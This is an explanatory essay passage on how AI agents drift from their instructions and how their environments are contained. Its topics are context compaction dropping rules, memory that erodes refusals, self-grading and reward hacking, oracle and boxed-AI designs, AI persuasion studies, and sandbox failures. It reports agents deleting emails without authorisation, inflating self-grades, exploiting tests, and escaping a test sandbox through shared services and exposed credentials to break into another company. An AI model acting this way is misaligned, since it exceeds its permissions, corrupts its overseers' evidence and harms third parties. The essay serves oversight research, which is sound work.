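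They suspect that a model writing a summary includes what it needs to continue the task, and it doesn't need the rules for that. Training may strengthen this tendency. Developers have begun to train summary-writing as part of the agent's run, as *CompactionRL* (2026) does, and *RECAP* (2026) points out that the final reward for the task supervises the summaries only indirectly. If that reward doesn't depend on whether the agent obeyed a rule, training doesn't reinforce summaries that preserve the rule.

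In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent behaves differently after compaction loses a rule. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails for deletion from an inbox and not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message asked it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

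The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Deletions followed in 28 of the 75 sessions where it was missing (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it was kept (8%). When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Some deletions remained, plausibly because some summaries had already changed the task to deleting emails.

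The test follows a real incident. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, to suggest what to delete from her inbox, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces her account, in which the agent went on deleting emails while she messaged it to stop. Her explanation is that the large inbox triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction as a result. Accounts differ on the damage. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records an attempt to delete emails, while a speaker quoted by Fortune (2026) claimed the agent had deleted the entire inbox.

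In Wang and colleagues' main tests, summarisers kept 17% of constraints, compared with 81% in Salle and colleagues' coding sessions. The set-ups were very different. Wang and colleagues inserted one constraint at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material, and most of their summarisers were smaller open models. Length alone made a large difference. In one of their datasets, the share kept reached about 90% when the text was 10,000 tokens long.

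Some software avoids part of the problem by always keeping the user's first message word for word, but the summary can still reword the request. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, studied such a set-up with OpenClaw's summariser. In one task, a user asks the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary's to-do list reworded this as sending the friend the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for, even though the user's original message was still in its context.

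To-do lists like this are common because the software prompts the model to write them. Of 29 summarising prompts that Min and Chen collected from widely used agent systems, 21 include a request for decisions or next steps, so a summary is partly a plan. They counted an entry as unsupported if neither the environment's outputs nor the previous summary established it. Only 3% of exact identifiers, such as names and numbers, were unsupported, compared with 68% of to-dos and 86% of entries about pending user requests. In 29 of the 35 failed runs they analysed, the agent caused the failure by carrying out a particular summary entry, and 22 of those 29 entries were unsupported.

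This count covers only failed runs. Successful runs presumably also followed unsupported to-dos, since a new plan has no source in the environment until someone carries it out. The 29 runs therefore show how failures happened, but not how likely an unsupported entry is to cause one.

Both papers propose a remedy. Min and Chen have a separate model judge each entry and delete the unsupported ones, which raised the share of tasks the agent solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%. This method depends on the user's message staying in the context, because the judge doesn't count that message as a source and could delete an entry that correctly restates one of its rules. Wang and colleagues instead extract the constraints into a separate list and append it to each summary, which preserved more than 90% of the constraints. A human overseer can also check this list against the original message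 in a minute.

That check is impossible if people can't read the carried-over text. OpenAI's *Compaction*, a page of developer documentation, describes an encrypted item that carries the earlier state and reasoning forward and is "not intended to be human-interpretable". A customer can keep a copy of the conversation from before compaction, but can't inspect the item to see which instructions it still contains.

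### Notes that the agent saves and reads again

Files survive compaction, so agent software uses them to store information that has to last. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code reloads several things from disk after each compaction, including the instruction file at the top level of the project, general rules and an automatic memory. Compaction folds instruction files from subfolders into the summary, and the agent reloads them only when it next opens a matching file. The folder where the researcher put the rule about saved models may therefore determine whether the research agent still has that rule on the third day.

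Saving the full conversation doesn't necessarily improve an agent's performance either. In one condition, Salle and colleagues wrote the full earlier conversation to a file and told the agent where to find it. Scores were no better than with an ordinary summary, and one model scored worse.

Some agents also keep notes from one job to the next. After each job, the agent writes down a short lesson based on what it did and the feedback it received. When a new request $x$ arrives, the software retrieves the stored lessons $E(x)$ that best match it, and the model produces

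$$y = \pi([x; E(x)]).$$

The parameters stay fixed, and the human's request arrives complete, with the agent's own notes attached.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models collect lessons from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. All seven became less safe. On one set of web tasks, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. To check whether longer inputs caused the increase, they ran a version in which agents update their lessons as they go, then replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was 51% with the lessons and 38% with the extra instructions.

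Lessons from harmless tasks made the agent behave less safely, probably because they describe how to get things done but not when to refuse. Retrieving more lessons at once made the problem worse. When Zhao and colleagues added lessons from requests the agent had refused, unsafe behaviour decreased, but the agent also began to refuse harmless requests.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured a larger drop in refusals in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. After the agent distilled strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, the share of harmful coding requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share it completed rose by less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so the agent still didn't produce working harmful code for many of the requests it no longer refused.

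Saved notes can also steer an agent towards good ratings at its employer's expense. A customer-service agent whose notes link refunds with happy customers may start offering refunds that nobody requested. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) calls this kind of drift "memory misevolution". The agent stores the runs that earned good feedback and later uses those that resemble its current task as a guide. Shao and colleagues built 40 such cases, and leading models took the shortcut to a good rating in more than 60% of them. They wrote the past experiences by hand, however, so the result doesn't show how often agents write such notes themselves.

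### Briefs for other agents

By the fourth day the research agent might divide the work and hand parts of it to other agents. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a working system in which a coordinating agent starts sub-agents to write mathematics in a form that a computer can check. A sub-agent cannot see the coordinator's conversation and acts only on the instructions, notes and files that the coordinator gives it, so the coordinator's brief takes the place of the human's instruction. By convention, sub-agents that work in parallel each edit only their own files, but nothing enforces this.

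Information also gets lost when sub-agents report back to the coordinator. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a sub-agent that could not open a web page because the site bars automated readers. The sub-agent didn't report this, and the coordinator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Coordinators also sometimes added unsupported information to their briefs, though single agents did the same in their search queries.

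A sub-agent that starts work on Friday may therefore get a brief based on the fourth summary of a message the researcher wrote on Monday. She set the task, but the model wrote the brief, and she would have to read it to find out whether it still includes her rule about saved models.

### Training on tasks that the model sets

During training, a system can write even more of its own input, because it can invent the tasks it learns from. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, so it produced all its own training games. The rules of each game determined what counted as a win, and AlphaZero had no influence over them.

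*Absolute Zero* (2025) trains one language model both to invent reasoning tasks and to solve them. Training rewards the model for inventing tasks that are hard but learnable, since it gains nothing from attempting tasks it always or never solves. An environment outside the model checks that each task is valid and provides feedback on the answers. With coding tasks, the model chooses what to practise, but it can't make a wrong program give the right output.

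In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the model also helps write the marking scheme. Its proposer explores an environment, such as a set of simulated apps, builds a task with several steps and records checkpoints along the way. The solver earns reward for each checkpoint it reaches, so it can learn even when every attempt at the full task fails. On AppWorld, a test with simulated apps, an agent trained without human-written tasks scored 59.67, close to the 62.65 of an agent trained on human data. The proposer chooses the checkpoints, but whether the solver has reached one still depends on the state of the environment.

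Conversational answers can't be checked against a rulebook or by running a program, so *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) scored its model's answers with a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The paper notes that the quality of the reward model's scores limits how good the trained model can become.

These systems all set their own tasks, but whether a system can change its verifier matters more for judging whether a rising score is real. In the notation introduced earlier, the verifier is $R$, and part of the set-up $c_t$ determines how it works. If no action can change that part, any flaws in the verifier stay the same, and researchers can take their time looking for them. If the system's actions can change that part, a higher score may mean better work or an easier test, and an overseer can't tell which from the score alone.

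A fixed verifier protects only the properties it checks. Shao and colleagues tested models trained with the Absolute Zero method and found that they had become less safe on several standard tests. When they repeated the training for 200 steps and measured safety every ten, it declined gradually. The code checker was presumably working correctly throughout, but it could not detect whether the model still refused harmful requests.

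### Grades that the model gives itself

The opposite extreme from AlphaZero is a model that decides its own reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) deliberately sets up this case. It starts with a short proof, similar to the delusion-box argument, that a model that can always give itself the maximum reward gives up some of it whenever it does honest work that earns less.

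The experiment used two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. In the control condition, the model only answered, and its reward was an external measure of accuracy. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the "self-grade" condition, the grade was the reward. The honest and self-grade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from whether the grade determined the reward.

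On summarisation, Llama's reward in the self-grade condition soon reached about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were around 0.20. Mistral also gave itself inflated grades, but its accuracy on arithmetic stayed at 0.75.

Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. In the self-grade condition, it reached about 0.92 on summarisation and 0.20 on film reviews. On summarisation, it was already about 0.55 in the honest condition, where the model gained nothing by exaggerating. The self-grade condition therefore added about 0.37, partly because grades rose and partly because the summaries got worse. Even the 0.55 may overstate the models' overconfidence, because the external measure, ROUGE, scores a summary by how much wording it shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words gets a low score.

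The experiment gives clear evidence for the narrow claim that training can teach models to inflate their own grades when those grades earn reward. The models need not have planned to get reward, because training would reinforce high grades that earned it, as Turner's account would predict. They did not break into anything either, since they were told to give a grade. Larger models might resist inflating their grades or do it less visibly, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with them. Africa and Ting also warn that separating grades from reward may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, because it could inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it.

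### Picking the best-graded of a hundred

Self-grades can mislead even if the grader is perfectly honest. Suppose an agent produces 100 versions of a program, grades them all and submits the one with the highest grade. Let $Q$ be a version's true quality, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the grade be

$$G = Q + E,$$

where the error $E$ is independent of quality, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Both follow a normal distribution. The grades then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$, and the highest of 100 normal draws lies on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Quality accounts for a share $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ of the variation in grades, so on average the same share of the winner's grade is real:

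$$\text{grade of the winner} \approx 2.51\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{its true quality} \approx \frac{2.51}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the winner's grade is about 3.5 and its true quality about 1.8. With a less accurate grader, $\sigma = 2$, the grade rises to 5.6 and the true quality falls to 1.1. The grader's errors average zero over all 100 versions, but the agent submits the version with the highest grade, which was probably graded too high.

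A longer search increases the exaggeration. With 1,000 versions and $\sigma = 1$, the winner's grade is about 4.6 and its true quality 2.3. The agent has found a better program, but it overstates the program's quality by 2.3 instead of 1.8.

A second grader helps to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's. If two graders with $\sigma = 1$ make unrelated errors and the agent chooses by their average, the winner's true quality rises from about 1.77 to 2.05. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, as might happen when a model grades the work of a closely related model, it rises only to about 1.82. An independent grader is even more useful for checking a winner that the first grader chose alone. Because it had no part in the selection, its grade will average about 1.77, which is the winner's true quality.

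All of this assumes that grading errors are accidental and moderate in size. A single version that exploits a fault in the test can get a grade of 10 when its true quality is 0, and it will then win almost every time.

### How often agents exploit their tests

The frequency of reward hacking varies widely with the model and the task. On ProgramBench, Salle and colleagues found reward hacks in most runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, even though they had picked tasks where hacking was less common. They therefore left the model's ProgramBench scores out of their comparison. In these runs the cheating began before the first compaction, while the rules were still in the context, so lost instructions can't explain how it started. They suggest that cheating could even cause the instructions to be lost, since an agent that is already breaking a rule may have little incentive to repeat that rule in its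 summary.

A verifier that the agent didn't write prevents the agent from choosing its own grade. In Africa and Ting's experiment, basing the reward on an external measure was enough to make reward and accuracy move together again. But such a verifier doesn't rule out hacking. ProgramBench grades submissions with a suite of tests, and a program copied from the original can pass the same tests as one the agent wrote itself.

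An independent grader can look at how the agent reached its result. In PostTrainBench, another of the tests that Salle and colleagues used, an agent has ten hours to improve a small language model. The benchmark measures the improved model's performance, and a separate model judges whether the agent trained on the test questions or swapped in a different model. At the end of the week, the researcher could similarly let the agent rank its versions by its own timings, then have a different system without access to those timings examine the top five and the commands that produced them.

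## How a system without a body affects the world

At the end of the week, the researcher picks one version of the training program and copies it to the company's main servers. The research agent has no network connection or robot arm, but its code now helps produce the company's next model. The researcher moved the code out of the agent's environment herself, because she had run the agent to get it.

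A useful system must affect something outside its boundary, because otherwise it could tell nobody anything. Even watching a system lets some information out. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes an extreme case in which the computers are safe but useless because they are buried in a dozen metres of concrete and nobody may go near them.

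### The confinement problem

Computer scientists studied a version of this problem decades before anyone ran AI agents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. A tax program, for example, has to read a person's income to calculate the tax. Lampson asked how the customer could be sure that the program passed no information to anyone else.

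The program could harm the customer by doing its job badly or by leaking the customer's data to the program's owner. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad work, short of certifying the program, but wrong results at least give the customer evidence for a complaint. He concentrated on leaks because they usually leave no sign.

Forbidding the program to call any other program would prevent these leaks. Lampson called this total isolation and judged it "quite impractical", because it would forbid even routine requests to the operating system. A looser rule lets the program call other programs that the customer trusts or has also confined. The customer then has to trust the operating system to block every route out, including routes that nobody designed to carry information. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously list all of these routes in a system of even moderate complexity.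 A customer who can accept some leakage can take the easier option of limiting how much information gets through.

Two features of the confinement problem look different when the program is an AI system. First, wrong output is evidence only if somebody recognises the error, and the researcher's quality test could not reveal that the agent had skipped data. Second, confinement by definition allows a program to deliver its results to the person who ran it, and that person is free to act on them.

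### An AI that only answers questions

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an "Oracle AI", a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. Making a superintelligent system's goals safe had proved considerably harder than expected, so they looked for a way to use one whose goals might be flawed. They concluded that even an oracle presents considerable challenges.

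An answer can have any effect that its reader can produce. Suppose a city asks an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, which of two bridges to repair first. It answers "the north bridge", so crews spend the summer there, and in the autumn the south bridge fails. If the oracle's training rewarded answers that led the city to consult it more often, it might give an answer for its effect on the city rather than its accuracy. An overseer who saw only the words "the north bridge" could not tell whether this had happened.

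Designers might also restrict what the oracle knows about people, since it can't tailor an answer to readers it knows nothing about. This is largely impossible for a language model, because it is trained on human writing.

### How much a narrow output can carry

Lampson's cheaper option, a limit on the amount of information, is easy to calculate for an oracle. If a channel can carry any one of $N$ different messages, its capacity is

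$$b = \log_2 N \text{ bits}.$$

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit. Twenty of them distinguish $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ messages, enough to pick out one person in a city of a million. A reply of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a much higher limit:

$$\log_2\left(100{,}000^{500}\right) = 500 \times \log_2 100{,}000 \approx 8{,}300 \text{ bits}.$$

That is about one kilobyte. Ordinary prose carries less, because most sequences of tokens are nonsense.

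Limits of this size work well for protecting something large. If a model's parameters fill 100 gigabytes, or $8 \times 10^{11}$ bits, a complete copy would take about 96 million replies at 8,300 bits each. But the limit has to apply to the total across sessions, because a thousand sessions of twenty yes-or-no answers carry 20,000 bits, more than two 8,300-bit replies.

Capacity is a poor guide to harm. Let $M$ be the set of possible messages, $f(m)$ what the reader does after receiving message $m$, and $H$ the harm that results. The worst outcome is

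$$\max_{m \in M} H(f(m)).$$

Capacity limits the size of $M$, so the system can cause at most $2^b$ different responses, but capacity does not limit $H$. If an engineer asks whether it is safe to restart a chemical plant, there are only two possible messages, and a false "yes" could kill people. A page of verse may have no effect, though it carries thousands of bits.

The reader's rule for acting, $f$, therefore matters more than the length of the answer. If operators decide in advance not to do anything irreversible in response to either answer, they limit the harm a one-bit output can cause. They could do the same for a longer output, but they would have to think through many more possible messages.

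### Answers that a proof checker must accept

Designers can also restrict which answers people will accept, for example to proofs that pass a proof checker, a program that compares every step of a formal proof with fixed rules of logic. People write down a theorem, the AI system supplies a proof, and the checker accepts or rejects it. An accepted theorem follows from its axioms regardless of what produced the proof, so people need to trust a fairly small checker instead of a large model.

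If people see only the proof checker's verdict, the output is one bit per theorem, and the system cannot get a false theorem accepted. It can still fail to supply a proof of a true one, so an acceptance is much more informative than a missing proof. If people also read the proof, the system can convey more to them. When a theorem has $N$ acceptable proofs, the system can choose among $N$ messages, all of which the checker would accept.

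This design assumes that the checker has no exploitable errors, that the system cannot edit it, and that the formal statement expresses what people want. The last assumption is often the hardest to meet. For example, the company could require the research agent to prove that its new program produces exactly the same model as the old one from the same data. That would rule out the version that skipped data, but also many legitimate improvements, because adding numbers in a different order on a computer can change the last digits of the result. The researcher could instead ask for a model of "nearly the same quality", but she would have to define quality formally, and her definition might be as coarse as her original test.

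Many questions have no suitable theorem. For example, which bridge to repair first depends on rust and traffic, and a proof about this would be only as reliable as the measurements used as its premises.

### An agent whose episode ends at the door

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) restricts what an agent gains from its output. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. To leave, the operator presses a button, which ends the episode before the door opens. The agent gets no reward for any remaining steps.

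At step $j$ of an episode with $m$ steps, the agent maximises only the expected reward for the rest of that episode:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j'=j}^{m-1} r_{j'}\right].$$

While the door to the operator's room is shut, nothing the agent prints can affect the outside world. By the time the door opens, the agent has already received every reward it is trying to maximize. It would therefore gain no reward by persuading the operator to do something outside, but it might gain a lot by misleading her inside the room.

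The agent has to learn a model of its world from experience. As in the wireheading debate, it can't tell from experience alone whether its reward is the number the operator types or the number the computer has stored. If it concluded that its reward was the stored number, it might gain by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later changed that number.

Cohen and colleagues give a lower prior probability to models that predict how the outside world changes during an episode. A model that needs $\ell$ cells of memory to predict what happens during an episode gets a prior weight proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 1/2$, ten extra cells divide a model's weight by 1,024. Predicting changes in the outside world should take more memory than treating it as frozen until the door opens.

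They then prove that the agent will probably, in the end, plan only with models in which its actions cannot raise its reward through the outside world. This probability approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes and whom it consults less and less often.

The proofs need several assumptions:

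- The true environment is among the models the agent considers. This requires such a vast set of models that nobody could run the algorithm.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that links the agent's reward to its effects outside needs more memory than the true model does. As partial support, the paper reports that memory use grew with the size of the environment among the better agents on a public leaderboard.
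- The room lets no information out while the door is shut, and nobody tampers with the computer.

The guarantee also sets no date by which the agent becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn early on that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This seems plausible, but the argument is informal, and it covers the period when the operator would most need a guarantee.

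Even if everything works as intended, the operator leaves with an answer, and the system is rewarded for answers that convince her. Correctness affects the reward only as far as she can recognise it. Cohen and colleagues think people can fix this fault by trial and error. When a solution turns out to be wrong, a better-informed team goes in and asks for the best argument against the next proposal. This works if people discover errors while the damage can still be repaired.

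Commercial training could easily break the design. A company that wants useful code has good reason to reward the agent for how well its code runs after people adopt it. Those rewards would arrive after the door has opened, so the agent would again have an incentive to influence what happens outside.

### Whether a system can borrow a body

Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI system without a body can affect the physical world through people who act on its answers. In the example on If Anyone Builds It, an AI is allowed to talk only to a woman called Alice, who hopes to get new technology from it. To build something that no human could have designed, Alice has to carry out steps she doesn't fully understand, which gives the AI the use of her arms and legs.

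This argument does not depend on the AI persuading someone to release it, though Yudkowsky and Soares think a sufficiently capable one could. Yudkowsky cites a private chat in which he played the AI and won a $20 bet by persuading the person playing the gatekeeper to let him out. This is weak evidence about machines because it was a single game between two people.

A system with internet access would have more options than Alice. According to *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, from If Anyone Builds It, such a system could pay, blackmail or trick people, or simply ask them for help. It could also do whatever a remote worker does from a computer, and it might take control of robots. The text compares it to crime bosses who ran their organisations from prison.

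The journalist Timothy B. Lee took the opposite side in a 2014 article for Vox. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) summarises his five reasons, the first of which is that genuine intelligence takes more than computing power. Sceptics of this kind think physical work limits what a digital system can do, as does tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain through practice and can't fully write down. They also point to institutions such as banks, courts and licensing bodies, which decide who may do what.

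People who expect AI to become very capable can share this scepticism. In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin now expects the industry to eventually build minds as intelligent as people's, but she still thinks that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it.

The dispute is partly about whether the system needs this mastery itself. A system that can hire a welder doesn't need to know how to weld. Hiring works well for anything that some people already know how to do, which includes most ordinary crime. It works less well for new technology, because nobody yet has the relevant skill. Alice would have to acquire it through failed attempts, and faster computing wouldn't speed up physical steps such as cooling metal. The sceptics' argument therefore seems a stronger reason to think that a system would be slow to do something unprecedented than to think that it couldn't do harm.

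Alice's skill also works as a check. If a job needs her judgement, she is well placed to notice that something is wrong and refuse. If she follows instructions blindly, she provides no check, but she also can't contribute much expertise.

Robots could remove the need for Alice. *If Anyone Builds It* claims that software holds today's robots back more than hardware does, and that developers have made impressive progress by training systems that control robots in simulation. This progress is only weak evidence against Constantin's view, because people have to build the simulators from what they know about the physical world.

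### Experiments on persuasion

Whether an AI system can get people to act is easier to test than most other questions in this dispute. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. The discussion lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted about a neutral topic.

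The human side included 56 elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in a major international competition. They chose the policy positions, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win bonuses. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three debaters came back and spent eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, which was 4.1 points smaller than that of the AI systems they then faced.

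The AI systems' advantage came largely from the amount of text they produced. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The restricted condition also tests the effect of narrowing a system's output. The unrestricted systems wrote about 1,900 words per conversation (words per reply times the number of turns), and the restricted ones wrote about 350. Output fell by more than 80%, but the effect on opinion fell only from about 14 points to a little under 10. Length and speed changed together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Still, it suggests that an overseer can't stop a system from persuading people just by limiting how much it writes.

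Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up. A reviewer who can open the agent's files can check claims more easily than a survey participant discussing policy, but the finding is still a reason to check a long, confident report against other evidence.

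In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. However, people may be more careful with larger sums.

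Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments responded, a median of ten months after their conversations. In this group the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people from the fourth experiment received a new bonus about four and a half months later, their earlier conversations had no detectable effect on what they gave. The fading matters a lot for a political campaign, which needs opinions to last until election day. It protects a gatekeeper much less, because she can approve a payment or grant access within minutes, and the approval stands after her opinion has changed back.

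Hackenburg and colleagues list several barriers that support the sceptics. Platforms use authentication and verification to control who can contact whom, and few people outside a paid survey will discuss policy with a stranger for 14 minutes. The persuaders in their experiments were all strangers to the participants, so people may still give more weight to a friend or a doctor. The AI systems were also told to persuade, so the experiments don't show how often an agent would try to persuade its overseer without being told to.

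### Buying, hiring and operating

An agent needs more than persuasive text to get physical work done. Buying something requires an account with money in it. Hiring somebody requires a worker who will take the job and a way to confirm that the work was done. Operating a machine requires access to the software that runs it.

People often give agents the access they use to affect the world. An agent was able to delete Summer Yue's emails because it had access to her inbox. Agents have also gained access that nobody gave them, as when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face's systems.

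*If Anyone Builds It* gives a few early examples of AI systems influencing what people do. Language models planned a storytelling event and invited people to it. In another case, a language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. When OpenAI switched off ChatGPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users, many of them demanded it back. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns and covert influence operations now reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters.

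These cases are strong evidence that a system without a body can get people to go places. They are much weaker evidence that it can get skilled work done, because nobody at the parade had to follow difficult instructions, spend weeks on a task or overcome a refusal from a bank. A better test would be to give an agent a budget and a physical job, such as having a small machine built to a specification, and record where people had to step in.

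Institutions limit an agent only while they still require a person to be involved. A bank can require a human signature above a certain sum, and a supplier can check who its customer is. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that commercial pressure works against such checks, because an AI system that can read email and use the web earns more than one that can't. The research agent faces one such check each week, when the researcher decides whether to copy its code to the main servers. If the company let the agent install the code itself, the agent could affect the next model without persuading anyone.

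## What keeps the environment closed, and how it failed in 2026

The researcher decides what the research agent's code affects only if nothing leaves its isolated servers without going through her. OpenAI also ran its cybersecurity tests in an environment it had checked and considered isolated, but in July 2026 its agents got out and broke into another company.

### What a sandbox has to guarantee

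Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, asked what people would need in order to test an AI system as capable as a person. The container has to keep the test safe, and it also has to give results that people can believe. They list six requirements:

- No unintended inputs or outputs. Internet access is the obvious one, but information that persists from one test to the next also counts.
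- Accurate records. A log should show the computation that took place, not what the system wants people to see.
- Reliable checks. The system should be unable to remove its tripwires (automatic tests that shut it down) or to inspect them in detail.
- Reproducibility. The same inputs should give the same result, so that people can rerun and study odd behaviour.
- A secure reset. People should be able to return the hardware to a clean state after each test.
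- Isolation between tests. Experiments running at the same time should have no way to exchange information.

Disconnecting a computer from every network, known as air-gapping, doesn't meet all the requirements on this list. It removes many inputs and outputs, but Babcock and colleagues point out that it doesn't protect the test data or the hardware. It is also hard to maintain, because developers may add a connection to get around a technical problem. The research agent's servers are air-gapped but still fail at least two requirements, because the agent's notes persist from night to night and its own code prints the timings that end up in the records.

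Testing is also circular, because a test of whether a system is safe to test may itself be unsafe. In one scenario, an agent learns to get high scores in Super Mario Brothers. It exploits bugs in the game, then bugs in the software that runs the game, because each step raises the score. It ends up running on an ordinary server, though it never had a goal outside the game.

Since any one barrier may have an undiscovered flaw, Babcock and colleagues recommend several layers, with alarms placed in the outer ones. Layers help most when they fail independently. Suppose there are three barriers, each with a 10% chance of a flaw that the agent can find. If the flaws are unrelated, all three fail with probability $0.1^3 = 0.001$. Now suppose all three rely on one login server, which has a 2% chance of failing and disabling them together. The probability becomes

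$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.001 \approx 0.021,$$

about 21 times as high. A fourth barrier that relied on the same server would hardly change it.

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, treat a sandbox as an experiment around a system, and they describe it with eight parts:

$$S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R).$$

For the research agent, $U$ is the agent under test and $E$ is the servers and the training program. $B$ is the boundary set by the file permissions and the lack of a network connection. $C$ covers what the researcher can vary, such as the task and the dataset. $M$ measures the run, $I$ lets her intervene, and $A$ is the evidence she keeps afterwards. $R$ is the residual risk, including everything nobody tested.

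They add a weakest-link rule, by which a claim about the system can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. If $N$ is the set of necessary kinds of evidence and $e_i$ the strength of each, then

$$\text{support for the claim} \le \min_{i \in N} e_i.$$

Evidence for the claim "the agent never affected another machine" can be graded from 0 to 3. The barriers might get a 3, but if the logs cover only a third of the traffic and get a 1, the claim gets at most a 1, because the agent could have left without anyone seeing it.

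### How far the boundary extends

A line drawn around the agent's own machine is usually too short. Write $x \to y$ if $x$ can make $y$ do something, whether by sending it a command, by using a password or by writing a file that $y$ acts on. The agent's effective environment is everything it can reach through a chain of such arrows:

$$B^* = \{\, y : \text{agent} \to \cdots \to y \,\}.$$

The environment is closed only if all of $B^*$ lies inside the boundary people intended. Two arrows that each look harmless can together break this condition.

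Many of these arrows come from shared services. Suppose the company lets the research agent's servers contact one internal service, which provides software packages. The servers can't reach the internet, but the service can, because it has to fetch the packages. It may also store files for everyone who uses it, so two agents that aren't allowed to communicate can both write there. OpenAI had an arrangement of this kind, and according to its technical report, its agents first exchanged messages using access that OpenAI had given them to install software, without exploiting any flaw.

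A credential, such as a password or a digital key, lets an agent do anything the credential's account is allowed to do. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the shared service. Agents also found credentials that users of other companies' services had accidentally exposed on the public internet. Keeping the environment closed therefore depended partly on how carefully people who didn't know about the test protected their credentials.

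Any program that trusts the agent's output is also part of the boundary. If the company's main servers installed whatever appeared in the research agent's output folder each night, the agent would control what those servers run even if the sandbox worked perfectly. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, treats cases like this as a separate category, with an example involving Pillar Security and the code editor Cursor. His other categories are containment that agents exploited, tests that people misconfigured, and a controlled study with a decoy system. He locates the weak point in infrastructure in three of the four categories.

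### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to find and exploit a flaw in software, then prove it has done so by retrieving a hidden text. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to measure its models' full ability. An internal research model that the company never meant to release was responsible for most of what followed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report describe the sequence of events.

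| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | In a training run, an agent left a request for a missing file on a shared service | |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and disallowed internet access |
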